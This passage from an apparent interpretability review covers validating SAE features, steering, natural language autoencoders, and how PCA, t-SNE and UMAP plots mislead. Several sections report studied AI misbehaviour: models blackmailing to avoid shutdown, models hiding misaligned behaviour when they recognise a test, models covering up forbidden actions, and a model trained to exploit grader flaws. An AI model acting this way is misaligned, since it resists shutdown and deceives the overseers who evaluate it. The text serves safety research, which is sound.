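| Description score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Partly random" features can still learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any one direction at right angles to that start. The best of 73,728 random directions in this layer would reach only about 0.1. In the versions that constrained the decoder, the encoder could also learn freely when each feature should fire. The result counts against the scores, which barely change under a severe handicap, but it doesn't show that trained features are no better than random ones.

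The same researchers also built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered just three of the features. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, but only 43% when some were much rarer than others.

### Deleting a feature and adding one

To find out whether the network uses a feature, researchers have to change it and watch the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this from the outside when they edited the copyright tag out of a horse photo. Inside the network, if a feature with direction *d* has strength *z* in the activation *h*, deleting it gives

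$$h' = h - z\,d$$

and adding it, or steering, gives

$$h' = h + \alpha\,d$$

where the researcher chooses α. The rest of the network then runs as usual. Subtracting from the real activation, instead of replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction, keeps the reconstruction error out of the comparison.

The red car from earlier has activation (3, 2, 0.5) for "car", "red" and "apple". Suppose the network's score for the answer "red" is twice the second coordinate. Deleting "red" then lowers the score from 4 to 0. Now suppose the layer has a fourth coordinate for "shiny", and every red car in the data is shiny. "Shiny" then fires whenever the network answers "red" about a car, so the two are perfectly correlated. But the score doesn't depend on the fourth coordinate, so deleting "shiny" leaves it at 4.

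Deleting a feature may have no effect even if the network uses it, because another part of the network may make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. A change in the output can mislead too, since a large enough push in almost any direction will disrupt it. The standard check is to add a random direction of the same length, preferably several, and see whether the behaviour changes as much.

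A random direction is a weak control, however. In a layer with 2,000 dimensions, its cosine with any particular direction that later layers rely on is typically about 0.02, so it will rarely change one specific answer. If the feature has a larger effect than a random direction, the effect isn't just due to the size of the disturbance. To show that the effect is specific to this feature and not shared by related ones, researchers also need to test other features of similar strength and frequency, much as Gerasimov and colleagues allowed for frequency when they masked stable and unstable features.

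### Features with the same label and different effects

In May 2026, Anthropic described two features in one of its models that both seemed to represent "green". They fired on the same token of the prompt "What is the color of grass?", had similar top examples, and directly promoted similar output words. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

The features differed in which later features they connected to. The one that had seemed inactive mostly fed features for hexadecimal colour codes, such as those used on web pages, and it did affect the network's answers to a different kind of prompt. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

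To test whether such connections help in general, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature steered the answer to a given prompt. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means the model always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5.

| Information given | Score |
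|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Top examples and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With five candidates, 0.355 corresponds to an average rank of about 2.4, against 3 for guessing. Connections to later features therefore help a little, but in this small test nothing came close to replacing the intervention itself. Top examples did poorly partly because the researchers had chosen features that looked alike. The result is still a reason to be cautious about labels, as are the low success rates that Jedryszek and Crook found for steering.

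The researchers found the same pattern in a safety test where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Several features appeared to represent desperation, but only one of them led Claude Haiku 4.5 to blackmail when added. That feature's later connections suggested that it was involved in acting on desperation, whereas the others seemed to be involved in discussing it.

### Are the categories useful?

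A feature with an accurate name and a real effect can still work poorly in practice. Smith and colleagues tested SAEs for recognising prompts in which a user intends harm, and compared the SAEs with a linear probe, an ordinary linear classifier trained on labelled activations. They hoped that a classifier built from a few meaningful SAE features would do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

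The training set contained 4,046 prompts to a Gemma 2 chat model, and the test set contained 3,850 from other sources, with disguises absent from the training set. Some disguises hid a harmful request inside a role play. Others put harmful-looking text in an innocent request, such as one asking only for synonyms of the text's key words. The linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, and training the SAE further on chats closed only about half the gap.

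A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse, which suggests the SAE discarded some relevant information. Smith and colleagues leave open whether the model has a single "harmful intent" concept that the SAE missed or the probe combines many concepts.

The SAE helped the researchers notice accidental differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could also detect such flaws. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a strong baseline.

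### Why two laboratories changed course

Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give SAE research a lower priority. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made the wider case in December 2025. The team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now favours problems that matter for safety, using measurable tasks to test whether a method works. It changed course because progress on the ambitious goal had been disappointing, the approximation error of SAEs showed no sign of going away, and existing methods struggled with large models that act over many steps. It also considered the behaviour of newer models more worth studying.

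The Google DeepMind team criticises its own SAE work because improving reconstruction at a given sparsity taught it little about what SAEs could do. In one of its examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Subtracting a direction for this awareness revealed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs didn't improve on it. The team still considers SAEs a powerful way to discover things nobody thought to look for, and describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several.

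Anthropic announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026. Its interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so investigators catch less by reading their output. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what was represented inside them at the time. Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving easier.

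Defenders of the older programme make two different replies. The first is that usefulness is the wrong test. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that curiosity drives important science, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) adds that if researchers must always beat simple baselines, only work that beats them will survive, whether or not it explains anything.

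A linear probe can read a property that the network never uses, as in Olah's example of "red", so a successful probe is weak evidence of how the network works. But a claim to understand a network still needs a test that it could fail, and Google DeepMind accepts a falsifiable prediction about the network as such a test. For example, a researcher who says that a feature drives an answer can predict how deleting the feature will change the answer.

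The other reply is that researchers have been decomposing networks in the wrong way. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that InceptionV1's mixed units, such as the one for cat faces and car fronts, should be attributed to the network's architecture and weak tools for studying it, rather than to superposition. Cammarata reports that with later architectural improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the last layer's units are easy to interpret.

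Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to language models in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They test their descriptions of units with methods including detection and simulation, and use random directions as a baseline, which is the right kind of control given Heap and colleagues' result. Cammarata calls the larger claim a working hypothesis. If correct, it supports studying mechanisms but removes much of the reason for training SAEs.

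### Describing an activation in text

All the methods so far assign an activation to entries on a fixed list, whereas a natural language autoencoder describes it in text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for a small squared error, so the text has the same role as the list of active features in an SAE.

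This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both on summaries written by another Claude model. At that stage the reconstructions typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which the verbaliser tried out descriptions and training favoured those that led to good reconstructions. This raised the variance explained to between 60% and 80%.

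To check whether the pair had developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse. During training, the descriptions also became better at revealing facts that the researchers knew from the context, though sometimes only slightly. On one such test, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

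Interventions provide stronger evidence. After Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the description of its activation mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits throughout the description. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. With this change, the model ended the second line in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

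In another test, the user asked for an odd number but a hidden instruction rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Editing "reward" to "penalty" produced more odd answers than adding a random vector. This is better evidence than the rhyme, because the edit mentioned neither odd numbers nor any particular answer. But the effect was fragile, and the experiment did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

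The method also helped with audits. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. In another test, AI agents had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Its makers had trained it on documents about a fictional study of flaws in the system that graded its answers, to make it exploit those flaws. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause without seeing the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help.

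The verbaliser in that exercise began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already encoded the documents. Some of what it wrote may have come from those weights rather than the activation it was describing. Comparing it with a verbaliser made from a model that had not been trained on the documents would be useful. The choice of layer also mattered, since a version trained on a later layer named individual oddities but not their common cause.

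The verbaliser's most serious limitation is that it makes false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors stayed about equally common throughout training, and that general themes were more reliable than details. Claims that recurred on neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. But they could check only claims about the input text. They had nothing to check claims about what the model believes or intends against, and such claims can't be traced to the part of the activation that produced them.

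Free-text descriptions are also harder to count than features. To measure how often Opus 4.6 seemed to recognise that it was being tested, the researchers described 50 random tokens from each transcript and had another model check the descriptions for signs of this recognition. This method flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. On the blackmail test, however, the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed, because the random tokens mostly missed the relevant passage. The researchers therefore recommend using the figures only for comparisons.

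Describing more tokens would reduce this problem, but each description is about 500 tokens long, which makes describing every token impractical in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. SAEs and linear probes need much less compute per token, so researchers can run them on the whole transcript to find the tokens worth describing.

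## Drawing categories as scatter plots

Feature names and text descriptions cover one item at a time. To show thousands of items at once, researchers usually draw a scatter plot in which each dot stands for a vector with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. A page has only two dimensions, so the plot needs a projection, a rule that assigns each vector a position on the page. The conclusions a reader can draw from two dots being close depend on that rule.

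The meaning of a scatter plot also depends on what its dots represent. They usually represent inputs or tokens, but in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which examines language models that detect suicidal thoughts, each dot is the decoder direction of one SAE feature. Dots that are close together in that plot represent features with similar directions, but Suvorikova and colleagues proved that such features need not fire on the same inputs. A caption should therefore state what each dot represents.

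### Reading a PCA plot

The axes of a PCA plot are the two directions along which the data vary most. The four weak-red photos vary along only two directions, so their plot preserves every distance:

| Photo | First component (car versus apple) | Second component (red) |
|---|---|---|
| Red car | 2.1 | 1 |
| Blue car | 2.1 | −1 |
| Red apple | −2.1 | 1 |
| Green apple | −2.1 | −1 |

However, plotting software often stretches the axes to fill a square frame. The four photos would then form a square, and colour would seem to matter as much as the object. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends making one unit the same length on both axes.

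When the data have more dimensions than a PCA plot shows, the plot leaves out some components. This can shorten the distances between dots but never lengthen them, so two dots that are far apart in the plot are at least that far apart in the original space. However, two dots that overlap in the plot may be far apart on a component it leaves out.

Readers can judge how much a plot leaves out from its share of variance, which equals the share of the average squared distance between points that the plot keeps. De Bodt and colleagues used a language model to turn 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia into vectors. The first two components contained 6.6% of the variance, so a typical distance in the plot was about a quarter of its real length. For cells from the mouse brain, the first two components contained 49%. Readers can't see this difference from the points alone, so each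 axis needs a label such as "PC1 (13%)". When the share is low, plotting further pairs of components helps. In a plot of human genomes, one group of people overlapped with others on the first two components but was separate on the third.

A high share doesn't show that the data have interesting structure. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied random walks, in which each point is the previous point plus a random step. For a long walk in very many dimensions, they proved that component *k* contains this share of the variance:

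$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

In a principal component analysis of a long random walk in many dimensions, the first component explains about 61% of the variance and the second about 15%. Plotting one against the other gives a smooth arc, even though every step is random. This matters when the dots have an order, such as successive layers or stages of training. Each layer adds a step to a language model's residual stream, so a smooth arc from the first layer to the last is weak evidence of an orderly process. A simulated random walk with the same number of steps would be the right comparison.

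A few extreme points can also hide the structure among the other points in a PCA plot. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) found that the first token of a text can have this effect in GPT-2 and LLaMa because its activation is so long, so they usually left it out or scaled every activation to length 1. They also found that the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, lie in a different region from those of feed-forward layers. Their PCA plots show averages over many texts, which makes groups look tighter than they are, but a UMAP plot of 500,000 individual activations showed the same separation.

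*HOLE* (2025), a tool for viewing clusters in activations, uses PCA partly because the same data always produce the same layout. But fitting PCA to each layer separately gives each plot its own axes, which makes layers hard to compare. Fitting the axes once and reusing them avoids this if the layers share a coordinate system.

### How t-SNE places the points

t-SNE and UMAP work differently. They first work out which points are neighbours and then look for a layout that keeps neighbours together.

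Suppose six points form two groups of three. The squared distance between two points is 1 if they are in the same group and 9 if they are not. (This arrangement needs five dimensions.) t-SNE gives each point *i* a set of weights that say how much every other point *j* counts as its neighbour:

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The number σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. If 2σ² is 4, each of a point's two group-mates has a raw weight of 0.78 and each of the three points in the other group has 0.11. Dividing by the total of 1.87 gives 0.42 for each group-mate and 0.06 for each point in the other group.

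Users don't choose σ themselves. They choose the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the program finds the σ that produces it for each point. In the example the perplexity is 3.4, and other values would change the weights considerably:

| Perplexity | Total weight on the two group-mates | Total weight on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% |
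| 3.4 | 83% | 17% |
| 5 | 40% | 60% |

At a perplexity of 5, all five other points count equally and the groups disappear. If a group has fewer members than the perplexity, some of the weight must go to points outside it, so a high perplexity can hide small categories.

Next, t-SNE averages the two weights for each pair and rescales them so that all the weights, *P*, add up to 1. It defines matching weights for the plot, where *D* is the distance between two dots:

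$$Q_{ij} = \frac{(1+D_{ij}^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+D_{kl}^2)^{-1}}$$

This formula falls off much more slowly than the bell curve used for the original data. Two dots must be about 32 units apart to have a thousandth of the weight of two dots on the same spot. Under a bell curve, exp(−*D*²), 2.6 units would be enough. The slow decline gives groups room to spread out and is one reason the gaps in a t-SNE plot are so wide.

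The program then moves the dots to make *Q* resemble *P*, by minimising

$$\sum_{i\neq j} P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

A pair with a *P* of 0.1 adds 0.23 to this sum if the dots are so far apart that *Q* is 0.01. If *P* is 0.01 and *Q* is 0.1, the pair contributes −0.02. Placing dots too close together raises the sum only indirectly, because the *Q* values must add up to 1 and true neighbours then get less. t-SNE therefore gives more weight to keeping neighbours together than to separating other pairs.

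The program starts from an initial layout. It first exaggerates the attraction between neighbours so that groups can form, then makes small improvements until it can find no more. The result may not be the best possible layout, and a different start can lead to a different result. Starting from a PCA plot makes the overall arrangement less arbitrary.

### What UMAP does differently

UMAP considers only each point's *k* nearest neighbours and ignores everything else when it calculates the weights. *MAPLE* (2026) describes how it builds a weighted graph of neighbours and then searches for a layout of that graph. The weight of a link depends on how much farther away a neighbour is than the nearest one, whose distance is ρ:

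$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

UMAP chooses σ for each point so that the point's weights add up to the base-2 logarithm of *k*. If *k* is 3 and a point's neighbours are at distances 1, 1.5 and 2, the weights are 1, 0.41 and 0.17. A point in a sparser region, with neighbours ten times as far away at 10, 15 and 20, gets the same weights. UMAP therefore loses the difference in density before it draws the plot. t-SNE also adjusts σ for each point and loses density in the same way.

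In the layout, linked dots attract each other, and dots in general repel each other. De Bodt and colleagues explain that UMAP produces tighter groups than t-SNE because its attraction is stronger, and that the methods' different formulas for the weights have little effect. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, UMAP separated broad topics more clearly, while t-SNE emphasised smaller ones, such as individual countries.

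### What a reader can and can't conclude

| In the plot | PCA | t-SNE and UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Two dots are close | They may differ on other components | They are probably neighbours |
| Two dots are far apart | They are at least that far apart | They are probably not close neighbours, but may not be far apart |
| A wide gap separates two groups | The gap is at least that wide | The width means little |
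| One group is larger or denser | It varies more or less along these two directions | Size and density mean little |
| A dot is far to the right | It scores highly on the first component | Nothing, since the axes have no meaning |

Even the existence of a gap between clusters can be misleading. De Bodt and colleagues plotted cells from developing brain tissue, which change gradually over time. UMAP and especially t-SNE emphasised separate clusters and didn't show the continuous development that other methods showed.

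People with ancestors from several continents tend to lie between the groups in a PCA plot, but t-SNE or UMAP may put them inside one group. These methods can also put an activation with several features, such as the red car's, inside one group.

### The same plot from almost unclustered data

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that a t-SNE plot can't show how strong the clusters in the data are. Their argument relies on what happens when someone adds the same number to every squared distance. For the six points, adding 100 multiplies every raw weight by the same tiny factor, which cancels when the program divides by the total:

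| | Original points | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a group | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance between groups | 9 | 109 |
| Distance within a group | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance between groups | 3 | 10.44 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| t-SNE weight on each group-mate | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| t-SNE weight on each other point | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Share of variance on the first PCA component | 86% | 24% |

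t-SNE uses only these weights to represent the data, so the same starting layout produces the same plot. Yet groups that were three times as far apart as their members are now only 4% farther apart than their members.

We can easily construct such points by giving each of the six its own new axis and moving it 7.07 units along that axis, which adds 50 + 50 to every squared distance. Real activations may resemble this if each token carries a lot of information unrelated to its category. The PCA plot would still separate the groups, but the share of variance would reveal the problem. Five equally important components would each explain 20% of the variance, so 24% is only slightly above that baseline.

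For any clustered data set, there is another with the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity, but whose own silhouette score is arbitrarily close to zero. Even a plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1, in which each group has collapsed onto a single point, can come from almost unclustered data. Bergam and colleagues also built such a counterpart to a real data set of 2,638 cells, and its plot was hard to tell from the original's.

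The groups in the impostor dataset are real, since every point has the same nearest neighbours as in the original data. The plot correctly shows which points belong together but hides how small the differences between groups are compared with the other variation in the data. This is a more serious problem when the differences are small enough to be noise. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart, changed the squared distances by at most 1%, and got very different t-SNE plots depending on the changes.

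Earlier proofs addressed the opposite question, whether real clusters show up in the plot. Shaham and Steinerberger proved in 2017 that the best layouts under t-SNE's predecessor keep well-separated clusters apart. Linderman and Steinerberger, and separately Arora, Hu and Kothari, then proved similar results for t-SNE with the step-by-step search that people use in practice. So sufficiently strong clusters produce islands, but islands can also appear without them. According to Bergam and colleagues, Yang and colleagues found real data with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show, and these data didn't meet the separation conditions in the proof by Arora and colleagues.

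Reducing the data with PCA first, as many people do, breaks the exact equality between the plots, but in tests, data with very different silhouette scores still produced similar plots. Adding the constant also changes UMAP plots, but the clusters looked much the same for the real cells and the impostor data, though arranged differently.

### One added point and a few distant ones

Adding a single point to the data can make t-SNE stop showing clusters that it would otherwise separate. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two bell-shaped clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the two groups. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the plot no longer showed the groups. In so many dimensions, the average is only about 0.7 times as far from a typical point as other points are, so it becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every point. Researchers who add an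 average activation or a cluster centre to their data as a landmark could cause this by accident. Computing the layout first and marking the centre afterwards is safer. Adding a single point affected UMAP less, though adding several still changed the shapes of its clusters.

t-SNE hides outliers. In a finished t-SNE plot of a large data set, the gap between an outlier and the other dots can be at most about 3.3 times the width of those dots, however extreme the outlier is, and it is usually much smaller. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the other transactions, while t-SNE mixed them together.

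### How researchers choose a method

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers that present visual systems for data analysis. They sorted the uses of projections into seven tasks and used earlier tests to decide which methods suit each task. One of these methods, multidimensional scaling (MDS), places dots so that the distances between them match the original distances as closely as possible.

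| Task | Better suited |
|---|---|
| Finding a point's neighbours | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Finding clusters | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Finding outliers | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Comparing distances between points | PCA, MDS |
| Comparing distances between clusters | PCA, MDS |
| Comparing the density of clusters | PCA, MDS |
| Judging how well known classes separate | PCA, MDS |

t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31, and researchers used both for all kinds of tasks, including those in the lower half of the table. In 44% of the papers they gave no reason for their choice of method. Interviews with 12 practitioners suggest one explanation, since three said they used UMAP because reviewers might object to anything less familiar.

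The table is a useful default, but its entries on outliers and on distances between clusters need qualification. The advice on outliers comes largely from a study in which people picked out stray dots in plots, and it conflicts with the findings of Bergam and colleagues. Measuring distances in the original space is a better way to find extreme activations. PCA is a poor guide to the distance between clusters when its two components contain 6.6% of the variance. Jeon and colleagues judged methods without considering their settings, because hardly any of the papers reported them.

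The last row of the table matters most for someone studying a network. Readers are likely to use a plot of activations coloured by class to judge how well the network separates the classes, but t-SNE and UMAP tend to exaggerate the separation.

Researchers in other fields also commonly misread these plots. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business for *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*. Researchers often used a projection first to confirm what they knew about the data and then to form new hypotheses. But a plot that recovers familiar groups shows only that those groups were strong enough to survive the projection. It is weak evidence that an unfamiliar cluster beside them is real.

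### Plots that change and plots that stay the same

In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 data sets, with the default settings of 15 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0.1. To compare two plots, they shifted, rotated and rescaled one to fit the other as well as possible and measured the remaining difference. The plots varied much more for some data sets than for others. For a data set made of circles in three dimensions, even the number of visible clusters changed from run to run.

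The other extreme was a single bell-shaped cloud of random points in three dimensions, which has no clusters. UMAP still showed denser and emptier patches, almost identical in every run, so a stable plot, like a stable clustering, can be wrong. The patches probably recur because a new seed changes the search for a layout but hardly affects the graph of neighbours. Points that happen to lie close together in the sample are therefore drawn as a clump every time. *UMAP* (2018), which introduced the method, warns that it can find structure in noise, especially in small samples, much as people find constellations among the stars.

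When a plot varies between runs, Nylund and colleagues recommend aligning all the runs and placing each dot at its median horizontal and median vertical position. If a dot lands on the left in 60 runs and on the right in 40, the median leaves it on the left, while the average would put it in the middle, where it never landed. They add that the median always gives a position from one of the runs, but this is true only for each coordinate separately. For example, a dot at (0, 0), (1, 5) and (2, 1) in three runs has its median at (1, 1), which occurs in none of them.

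One remedy for plots that are stable by accident is to change the data before each run, by adding noise or leaving out some points, and then take the median across runs. Noise of 1% or 5% of the data's standard deviation reduced the false patches and had little effect on standard measures of quality. Larger changes preserved the overall arrangement better but blurred the local neighbourhoods.

A median plot looks like an ordinary plot and doesn't show how much the dots move between runs, so the researchers tried several ways to show this variation. The simplest are to colour each dot by how far it moves, or to print a row of plots from the most typical to the most unusual. Other options are to draw an ellipse around each dot's positions, trace its movements with lines, or show where dots accumulate over all the runs. Nobody has tested which of these helps readers most. For a paper, a row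 of small plots is probably the best choice because it needs no explanation.

Repeated runs also help with plots of language models. When Ning and colleagues reran UMAP on LLaMa activations, attention and feed-forward outputs separated every time. In some runs, however, a few points were so distant that all the others were crowded into a small part of the plot.

### Measuring the quality of a projection

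De Bodt and colleagues score a plot in two ways. The first score is the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours in the original space that are still among its ten nearest in the plot. The second is the correlation between distances in the original space and in the plot. On their four data sets, t-SNE did best on neighbours, while PCA and MDS did best on distances.

The neighbour score also shows how far to trust that close dots are true neighbours. With 10,000 points, a random layout would score about 0.001, so 0.4 is far better than chance. But a score of 0.4 still means that, on average, six of the ten dots nearest to any given dot are not its true neighbours.

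Other common measures include trustworthiness, which penalises false neighbours in the plot; continuity, which penalises lost neighbours; and stress, which measures errors in the distances. In *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing a measure that fits the task, such as one designed for clusters if the plot is meant to show clusters. All of these measures are better for comparing plots than for judging one on its own, because a single score, such as a stress of 0.2, is hard to interpret, a problem van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) raise in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*

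Van der Hoorn and colleagues suggest checking the neighbour weights before drawing anything. For each point, they calculate precision, the share of its weight that goes to points with the same label. In the example with six points and a perplexity of 3.4, precision is 0.83. They also calculate recall, which reflects how many of the points with the same label the point is linked to. If precision is low, no layout can separate the classes, and the cause is either the data or the settings. If both are high and the plot mixes the classes, the problem is the layout.

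None of these scores measures how strong the clusters are. For the six points, adding 100 to the squared distances changes neither the order of the neighbours nor the correlation with distances in the plot, so both scores from de Bodt and colleagues stay the same, while the silhouette falls from 0.67 to 0.04. The silhouette in the original space should therefore be reported with any t-SNE or UMAP plot used to show clusters.

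### Clustering after projection

A clustering method run on a UMAP plot would base its clusters on the plot's exaggerated gaps between islands. Those clusters would look convincing in the plot because they came from it. De Bodt and colleagues advise against any further analysis of two-dimensional projections. They coloured one of their own plots by clusters found in it, but warn that these clusters serve only as annotation.

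Reducing the data to between five and ten dimensions with UMAP and clustering it there is more defensible. Some researchers report promising results, but De Bodt and colleagues think the approach needs more testing.

Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, tried it on DeepRx, a network that decodes radio signals. They ran HDBSCAN on one layer with the same settings twice:

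| | Samples in clusters | Clusters | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| After UMAP to five dimensions | About 24,000 | 1,176 | No clear physical meaning |
| Without UMAP | About 19,000 | 139 | Some contain very noisy or very clear signals |

The version with UMAP had the best coverage, but the researchers suspect that UMAP split continuous data into pieces. In other layers, it sometimes helped HDBSCAN assign nearly every sample. However, the results varied so erratically with the layer and the settings that the researchers stopped using UMAP for clustering.

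In an early layer, HDBSCAN put almost all the clustered samples into one group, and a UMAP plot, used only for display, showed a continuous band ordered by how noisy the signal was. This makes sense, because conventional receivers also adapt gradually to noise. UMAP tends to break up continuous data, so an unbroken band is better evidence of continuity than islands would have been of separate categories. The layer apparently has no separate categories to extract.

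### A procedure for making the plot

1. Find the categories in the original space, or after PCA has reduced it to some tens of components, and use the plot only to display them. Colour the dots by cluster. For features, draw a separate plot for each one and colour the dots by its strength.

2. Draw a PCA plot with the same colours and print the share of variance on each axis. If the groups are clear in the t-SNE or UMAP plot but not in the PCA plot, they may differ on later components or be weak. The silhouette score in the original space helps to tell which.

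3. Repeat the t-SNE or UMAP plot with several seeds and several neighbour counts, for example 15, 50 and 200. Then repeat it on random subsamples, because new seeds alone won't expose accidental clumps.

4. Shuffle each coordinate separately across the inputs, run the same projection with the same settings, and print the result next to the real plot. If the shuffled data also form islands, the islands in the real plot are not evidence of categories. The real data may still look different simply because they are elongated, so a single bell-shaped cloud with the same covariance matrix is a stricter comparison.

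5. Make the dots small and partly transparent, and draw them in random order so that no group covers another. Remove the tick marks and axis labels from t-SNE and UMAP plots, since they suggest that readers can measure distances.

6. State in the caption what a dot represents, which inputs or tokens are missing, the software version, the settings, how many runs there were and how the printed one was chosen.

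## Drawing categories as network diagrams, trees and matrices

A scatter plot gives each item a position, but it doesn't show which pairs are related or how strongly. Network diagrams, trees and matrices show this, and one set of distances is enough to draw all three. The table gives the distances between the six points from the section on clustering.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
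| A | 0 | 2 | 3.2 | 7 | 7.3 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 7 | 10 |
| C | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 7 |
| D | 7 | 7.3 | 4.1 | 0 | 2 | 3.2 |
| E | 7.3 | 7 | 4.1 | 2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| F | 10 | 10 | 7 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |

A matrix plot shows the table of distances between points, with colours in place of the numbers. A node-link diagram draws each point as a dot (a node) and joins two dots if the distance between their points is below a threshold. A dendrogram is the tree that hierarchical clustering produces.

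| | Node-link diagram | Dendrogram | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Whatever the layout program chose | Height shows where groups join | Row and column identify the pair |
| Length | Usually nothing | Vertical length shows the gap between joins | Nothing |
| Order | Nothing | Partly arbitrary | Chosen by the author or a clustering method |
| Colour | Usually the group | Usually the groups below a cut | The similarity |
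| Common mistake | Reading nearby dots as similar | Reading neighbouring leaves as similar | Reading blocks as proof of groups |

### Node-link diagrams

Most layout programs treat links as springs that pull linked dots together, while all dots push each other apart. Two unlinked dots can still end up side by side for lack of room, and a new random seed can give a different arrangement. A dot in the middle isn't necessarily important. Line thickness is a better way to show a link's strength than line length, since a long line doesn't necessarily mean a weak link.

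Node-link diagrams become hard to read as they grow. *Developing and evaluating quilts for the depiction of large layered graphs* (2025) describes an experiment in which they beat matrices at only one of seven reading tasks, finding paths, and lost that advantage when the network had 100 nodes. *On Time and Space* (2022) summarises other experiments with better results for node-link diagrams, including on memory and on questions about connections. One study had about 600 participants, but its networks had only about 50 nodes. A node-link diagram is therefore a good choice for a few dozen nodes when the reader needs to follow a path, and a matrix is usually safer for hundreds of nodes.

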